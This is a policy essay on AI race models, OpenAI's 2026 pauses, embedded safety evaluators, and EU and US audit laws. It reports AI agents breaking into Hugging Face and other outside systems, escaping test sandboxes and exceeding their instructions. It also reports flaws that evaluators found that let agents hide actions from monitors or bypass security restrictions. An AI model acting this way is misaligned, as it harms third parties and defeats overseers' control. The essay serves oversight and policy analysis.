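The model's most surprising result is that information about capabilities tends to increase the danger. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety, because cutting safety to 0.9 would raise a team's chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent but lower its chance of winning safely from 50 to 49.4 percent.

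If each team learns only its own capability, the chance of disaster rises to 33 percent, because a weak team knows it has little hope of winning without taking risks. If both capabilities become public, it rises to 42 percent. Teams that are nearly level cut safety almost to nothing. A team that is far ahead can be more careful, but it can't be more than completely safe, so the safety gained when the gap is wide doesn't offset the safety lost when it is narrow.

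More competitors also increase the danger in this example. With a third team, the chance of disaster is 33 percent even if no team knows how capable it or its rivals are.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager model a race in which a better score only improves a team's odds of winning, whereas in the earlier model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. A race is more decisive the more a small advantage matters. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases a team's chance of winning. Rivals who learn that they are close take more risks, while rivals who learn that they are far apart take fewer. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, so publishing capability scores is not always harmful.

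Both models are about knowing a rival's capability, but Anthropic's second promise depends on knowing about a rival's safeguards. Two companies that both made that promise could each hold back if each could see that the other was being careful, but without that evidence both would be free to continue.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed its own work several times in 2026 while it was at or near the lead in AI development. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it also paused internal work on Astra, an unreleased model that might have reached the Critical level of cyberattack capability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

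On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources to safety. Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

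In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixing the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its limits.

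The size of OpenAI's lead explains little of this. In the spring, its best model was less than three months ahead of Google's and Anthropic's, if it was ahead at all. The race model predicts that a company in that position will skimp on safety if complete safety requires large sacrifices. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, also spoke of the need to prepare for similar developments outside the company. His comment suggests that OpenAI is not confident of a long lead.

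The incidents explain more about the pauses, which followed them closely and covered the kinds of work that had gone wrong. The pauses were also due to end when the security work was done, whatever competitors were doing. Amelia Glaese, who leads safety research at OpenAI, said that staff would be unable to proceed until the new requirements were met. Growing model capability was also a trigger. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported OpenAI's statement that it was tightening its standards more broadly as its models grew more capable. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first Critical model.

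Public pressure is hard to separate from the incidents that caused it. OpenAI paused some releases and some internal training. A company that cared only about appearances could have delayed its releases and kept training internally, where outsiders can't see. But OpenAI announced the pauses as scrutiny was growing and could expect some credit for them. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been good business, since customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

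The race model leaves out accidents of this kind. Its only disaster comes at the end and harms everyone equally. OpenAI's accidents came early, and much of the burden fell on OpenAI, which had to investigate them, warn more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and repair its own systems. A company therefore has a selfish reason to prevent such accidents even in a close race.

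OpenAI's lead may still have limited how long it was willing to pause. Two weeks is short even for a company with a lead of two or three months, so by the model's measure OpenAI gave up little by pausing. A pause longer than the lead would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI puts safety before its competitive position.

### When first place lasts seven weeks

Anthropic's lead condition is hard to apply when a model typically keeps first place for only about seven weeks. Suppose Anthropic were 2.7 months ahead and considered a lead of under one month insignificant. If its competitors kept their usual pace while it waited, its duty to delay would end after 1.7 months. That would be long enough to fix a faulty security system, but probably not to solve a research problem such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims. If Gan is right that followers slow down as they catch up with a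 leader that has stopped, the delay could last somewhat longer.

Anthropic has not defined "significant". The duty may also never begin, because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and public scores cover only models that companies have released or let others test. OpenAI, for example, worked on Astra internally for weeks before beginning to release it. Anthropic would have to guess what its competitors had in development, and the policy sets no penalty for overestimating them.

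The condition also restrains companies least when the race is closest, which is when they behave most dangerously in the race model. A company that is far ahead would have room to be careful even without a pledge. The promise to match careful competitors could restrain companies more in a close race, because it does not depend on anyone being ahead. For that promise to work, companies would need reliable evidence of one another's safeguards, which the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit might be able to provide.

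## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders have to see more than a company's finished models to judge its safeguards. Until 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders in mostly to test models shortly before release. In September 2026, both companies promised evaluators roughly the access an employee has. By December, OpenAI had signed much narrower agreements with four organisations, and Anthropic had chosen a firm that was already its business partner.

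### Government tests before release

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025) signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. OpenAI has a similar voluntary agreement with UK AISI. The institutes can tell a company what they find, but the company decides what to fix and when to release the model.

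OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of what such tests can find. In ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, CAISI discovered two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. Its testers combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The discovery was valuable to OpenAI's customers, but it revealed little about how the company trains its models or supervises them internally.

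In June 2026, a day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI proposed that CAISI be required to assess the most capable models before release. It also argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may release them (CSO Online, 2026). Such a law would give the government more information but would let it delay the leading developer only for as long as the assessment takes.

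### The limits of testing finished models

Private evaluators have had little time for their tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, had four working days to test Astra before its release, one fewer than it had agreed with OpenAI, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days.

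Independent evaluators have not always controlled their own reports. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results (METR, 2026).

That summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Claude models escaped supposedly sealed tests and got into outside organisations' systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face behaviour, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its reasons are good. A model can do damage while only the company's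 own staff are using it, and the extent depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI that summer. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, which grew to six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. More access would not have solved that problem without more people or time.

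The other was a trial from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, though they worked under escort and on OpenAI's devices. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get round security restrictions and use all of their users' permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes when they published a summary in October.

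### The promises of September

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators who could watch training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same and to give evaluators "employee-like access". The two companies were close rivals, and each risked less by opening up if the other did too. OpenAI published principles for the work ten days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles give companies time to fix what assessors find before anyone publishes it.

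Anthropic had by then named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and was discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. They have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. A critical report by Faculty could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

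On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. One of its four measures is to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess each company's safety practices. The one-page accord contains no rules for how to conduct these assessments. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

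These checks count as negotiated, though the companies were under pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links OpenAI's agreements to political pressure. They came in the same week that California sued over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The AI newsletter thezvi says no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI could probably have refused and, given its size, withstood the damage to its reputation and the added demands for regulation.

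### What the evaluators signed

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. The table compares the main terms for three of these organizations with the terms for Faculty at Anthropic.

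| | Faculty at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, with details unsettled in October | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A few models, selected tests of model behaviour, past transcripts |
| Staff and time | An Accenture team led by Faculty | Six people for four months | First of two planned assessments | Six weeks from early December, with staff OpenAI approves |
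| Money | Anthropic pays | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | METR takes no fees from AI companies | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Publication | Anthropic reserves approval of new evaluators' reports | Two reports by Apollo | METR's findings, after redaction | One report, on released models only |
| What the company may redact | Unsettled in October | Confidential information, including evidence | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
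| Disagreements | Unsettled in October | Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a finding | OpenAI's dispute procedure | Appeal to executives, then to a board committee |
| Power to stop a model | None announced | None | None | None |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that hard tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests missed. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation.

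Goodfire's work is closer to contract research. It will use its own software to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. The newsletter cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run, much as IAEA inspectors in the United States can choose only among the sites the government lists. Evaluators and inspectors with this kind of access can catch mistakes in what they see, but learn little about what the host has left out.

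### How far this is from an employee's access

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour that METR had proposed in October.

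The limits on conversation are perhaps the most serious. Apollo may suggest people to interview, but it can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees do not see everything either, but they can hear about a problem by chance and ask whoever knows about it, while an evaluator without those opportunities has to know in advance what to ask for.

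OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo would find it hard to tell if OpenAI broke this promise, since it can't see what OpenAI withholds.

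Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI both feared evaluators' staff could carry secrets to their rivals. The lead changes often, so a company could lose it if a rival stole a training method. The measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The first might discourage staff from speaking openly. The second would quickly use up the supply of experts, because only a few dozen organisations in the world do such evaluations.

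Information that matters for safety can also be commercially valuable, so the trade-off between transparency and security is hard to avoid. If a new training method makes a model both more capable and more deceptive, an evaluator can't fully explain the danger without describing the method. But companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and people they hire to attack their networks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests borrowing the safeguards used in those cases, such as showing the most sensitive material on site to only a few members of a team. The need to protect secrets would justify close control over what information leaves the building, but not a list of approved employees.

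### Who controls publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. If Anthropic has that right over Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, then Faculty has less freedom than Amodei promised. OpenAI said it wanted only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators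 could disclose major redactions. Reuters had seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" is defined broadly, such a clause could give a company nearly as much power as formal approval.

The terms for outside evaluators have improved in some respects. After the summer trial, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Under the November agreements, Transluce and Apollo can publicly explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. At Anthropic, METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let the company suggest edits but gave METR final approval of the text.

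Other restrictions remain. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which matters because the summer's incidents happened during internal use. Its full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors would know of a problem that the public could not read about.

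### The dismissal of three employees

Before the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators. According to the newsletter, the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration.

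The three say that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, described seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Balesni reported asking colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already committed to far more, and said nobody had a good answer.

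The terms that the evaluators published support the three dismissed employees' complaint about access, although the three have reason to think badly of OpenAI. The dismissals may also make other employees more cautious about what they tell evaluators, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three.

### How much assurance the arrangements give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much a reader can conclude from an audit. At AAL-1, auditers examine one system for a limited time and depend heavily on information from the company. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, auditors rely even less on the company's statements, and at AAL-4 they check continuously and can rule out any serious deception by the company.

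In January 2026 the paper rated the best existing practice at AAL-1 and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described the top two levels as not yet feasible. Its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so the people who would carry out such audits helped write the standard.

OpenAI's November agreements probably fall between the first two levels. The evaluators see training data, unreleased models and the models' raw written reasoning, which is more than most outside testers have seen. But each examines one part of OpenAI's work, using records and staff chosen by OpenAI, and none is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety policy. If Anthropic gives Faculty the access it has promised, that arrangement could reach AAL-2 in depth. Its independence would still be doubtful, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be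 free of commercial influence and Accenture has other business with Anthropic.

The paper also calls for standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but its four assessors differ widely in scope and length of stay.

### What leverage an evaluator has

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, said in NPR's report that "the companies can almost dictate terms". An evaluator that loses access can no longer do its main work, and the company can invite somebody else. Refusing payment reduces this dependence but does not end it. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. METR and Redwood also acknowledged that, when writing and redacting their Hugging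 Face report, they weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions in response to OpenAI's feedback.

An evaluator's main threat is to leave and explain why. The threat has some force because a company that wants public trust needs evaluators the public trusts, and there are few of them. It would be stronger if evaluators all insisted on the same terms. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter in September setting out minimum conditions, among them broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. But Apollo joined OpenAI's programme even though it thought the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. It may have judged that some access was better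 than none and could lead to more. If every evaluator reasons that way, a company has little need to improve its offer. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, which would make access depend less on a company's goodwill.

Apollo was soon in a public dispute with OpenAI over the scope of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had called the right to explain the work's conditions and limits an essential part of the agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the assignment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating it as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo's right to complain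 publicly let outsiders learn of the limits before they read the findings, though it had not prevented the dispute.

Apollo had not published its two reports at that point, and Transluce's six-week assessment was only due to begin that month. The clearest results of embedded work in 2026 therefore came from the summer trial, which began before either company made its September promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the first assessment with a second of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. They had not settled the details when they announced the plan.

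## The EU AI Act and US state audit laws

The evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic see what the companies agree to show them. Governments can demand more if a company needs their market or operates on their territory. To impose checks, the European Union relies mainly on its market, and American states on their jurisdiction.

### What the Commission can do

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. Every provider must document its models, summarise the training content and have a copyright policy. If a model could cause large-scale harm, the provider must also test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The news site Arab48 (2026) notes that these duties apply even if the model is released under an open licence.

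The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

The Commission's AI Office usually begins by asking for documents. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model.

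### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says 24 August. In one set, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. Chinese companies were among the recipients.

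OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

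Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that every company had answered the first safety questions by early November. But on 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Both companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires. Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said formal investigations were a possible next step.

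The Commission may also face a legal challenge over how far its powers extend. The AI Act exempts some research, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. Virkkunen says the rules apply throughout a model's life. If the lawyers are right, the EU can punish a company for what its product does to customers but has much less power over accidents during development, which caused the most alarm in 2026.

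### Binding companies from a distance

No European company is close to the lead in AI, but the European Commission can still impose rules on the leading developers because they want European customers. It can base fines on a company's worldwide sales, and it can review documents without having inspectors in San Francisco. A company that changes its testing to satisfy the Commission will often make the same change everywhere, since running two safety programmes for one model is wasteful.

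The companies can respond by withholding their models from the EU. In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. When it released them that September, the licence excluded people living in the EU and companies based there. The dispute was mainly about data protection law. Meta lost little revenue because it was giving the models away, but a company that sells access would lose more. The public may not always notice when a company withholds a model, and Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not comment on which versions were available in the EU.

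Delaying a model's release in the EU would cost a developer less than leaving the EU market. Suppose a developer makes a profit of €2 billion a year in the EU. Leaving would cost it that much every year, while delaying a model by two months would cost at most about €330 million. A credible threat of delay could therefore win concessions from a regulator even if nobody believes a threat to leave.

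A developer's threat to withhold or delay a model in Europe is stronger when the developer has a larger lead. If its model is far better than any other, European customers suffer without it and will press the Commission to give way. If a rival is two months behind, a two-month delay gives the rival time to offer those customers something just as good. The short leads among American companies therefore strengthen the Commission's position, unless the companies all stay away together.

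### The state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers similar developers but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

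Neither law requires developers to hire an outside auditor. Illinois's SB 315, which lawmakers passed in May 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year starting in 2028.

Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches to auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, with some protection from lawsuits as the incentive, making it a negotiated check. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct, but it would not itself have required anyone to hire an auditor.

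Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. OpenAI was less supportive and asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead. Both companies spoke well of the RAISE Act after New York's governor signed it, but also called for a federal law. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint that described SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as an emerging consensus for Congress to adopt.

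A leading developer has good reason to want such laws, because they slow its rivals too. They also make it harder for a rival to gain by being careless, which is the situation in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies let them relax their safeguards. A less admirable reason is that a fixed cost hurts a small follower more than a rich leader. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the top tier. But the revenue thresholds in the state laws exempt most start-ups, so this motive probably explains little of the companies' support.

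### The federal bills

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced on 23 July 2026. It places developers in three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and its spending figures cover AI development over three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
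|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pass an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Retain a licensed verifier who can see unredacted records at any time |

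Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day. The verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would rely heavily on judgement, since nobody can yet measure the benefits or the risk well. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The penalty for defying a suspension order would be up to $10 million a day.

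These verifiers would have the access that the embedded evaluators at OpenAI lack, and a legal way to stop a model. But developers would still hire their own verifiers, and could presumably favour lenient ones. The bill tries to limit this through government licensing and an annual report to Congress on how independent the verifiers are.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill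 might not have applied to that attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, whereas the FRONTIER Act covers internal use.

### Attempts to override the states

Companies that accept audits often want one national rulebook in exchange. OpenAI's blueprint would copy the state laws into federal law and then stop the states from adding to them. Khan warns that Congress could restrict the states years before the federal system works, because the tests and qualified assessors do not exist yet. In the meantime, developers would answer to neither the states nor a functioning federal system. Unlike OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic's proposal eight days later would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

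The federal government has tried several times to override the states:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws and made some broadband money conditional on states not having "onerous" ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.
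- In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that a transparency bill there was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).
- In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years. 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze.
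- In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules can displace conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the privacy group's reply that the agency has no such authority.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, and is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Neither federal bill had passed by the start of December.

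### Fines and detection

A heavier fine deters cheating, but it also makes a market less attractive to honest companies if regulators sometimes fine them by mistake. Suppose a market is worth 25 to a developer and following the rules costs 20. Secretly breaking them avoids that cost and brings an extra 30. The regulator wrongly fines a compliant developer 5 percent of the time, and a developer that leaves the market gets nothing.

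| Fine | Chance that a cheat is fined | Value of complying | Value of cheating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50% | 0.5 | 10 | Cheat |
| 120 | 50% | −1 | −5 | Leave |
| 90 | 70% | 0.5 | −8 | Comply |

With a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat, no fine works, because it would have to be above 111 to stop cheating and below 100 to keep an honest developer in the market. With a 70 percent chance, any fine between about 77 and 100 works. Fewer mistaken fines also help, by making compliance more attractive relative to both cheating and leaving the market.

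The range of fines that would work also depends on the size of the market. If the market were worth 100 instead of 25, any fine between about 111 and 1,600 would work even with the poorer detection. The EU can therefore impose heavy fines with less risk of driving companies out than a small state can. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a warning from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, that some services may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. Schruers was speaking for the industry, but his argument is sound for services that earn little in a state.

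Better detection makes complying more costly when it requires deeper access. If the inspections in the last row of the table raised the cost of complying from 20 to 25, by taking up staff time or exposing secrets, the developer would leave after all. Still, the Commission can already impose large fines, and it learned of some incidents from newspapers, so it probably has more to gain from better information than from a higher maximum fine.

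### Supervisors with legal powers

Bank regulators get much of their information from supervisors who monitor a bank continuously. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest banking groups. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes similar supervision for AI. The law would forbid developers from training a model above some threshold of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, attend meetings and question staff at any level. They could begin with informal advice and, if they found serious risks, delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence.

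Supervision suits a field in which nobody knows what the rules should be, because supervisors can learn before they restrict anything. They would also see models that a company uses only internally, which pre-release tests miss. There are few leading developers, so a dedicated team for each is affordable. But Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal justifies giving officials so much discretion.

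Regulatory capture is a serious danger. Supervisors who spend years with a company may come to see things its way, or hope for a job there at several times their salary. Outsiders would struggle to notice because much of the supervisors' work is confidential. Bank regulators try to prevent capture by rotating staff, making them wait before joining a bank they supervised, and examining the same issue at several banks at once. But when a supervisor moves on, the regulator loses knowledge of the company that took years to build.

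Governments also lack expertise. Khan points out that under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it is meant to test. Khan thinks that with only about five leading developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. The government would still have to hire people whom the companies also want. Supervisors who hold companies' secrets would also be a target for hackers, though they could reduce the danger by examining the most sensitive material on company premises.

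Even well-informed supervisors may not act. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. AI supervisors would find it even harder to know when to step in, because there is no agreed measure of a model's safety comparable to a bank's capital.

The opposite fear is that supervisors will act too readily, or against companies the government dislikes. Developers may also not know how to comply if compliance depends on an official's judgement. The FRONTIER Act tries to reduce this danger by limiting its emergency powers. A provisional order to suspend a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary of commerce made a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have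 to justify the order, and could then go to court.

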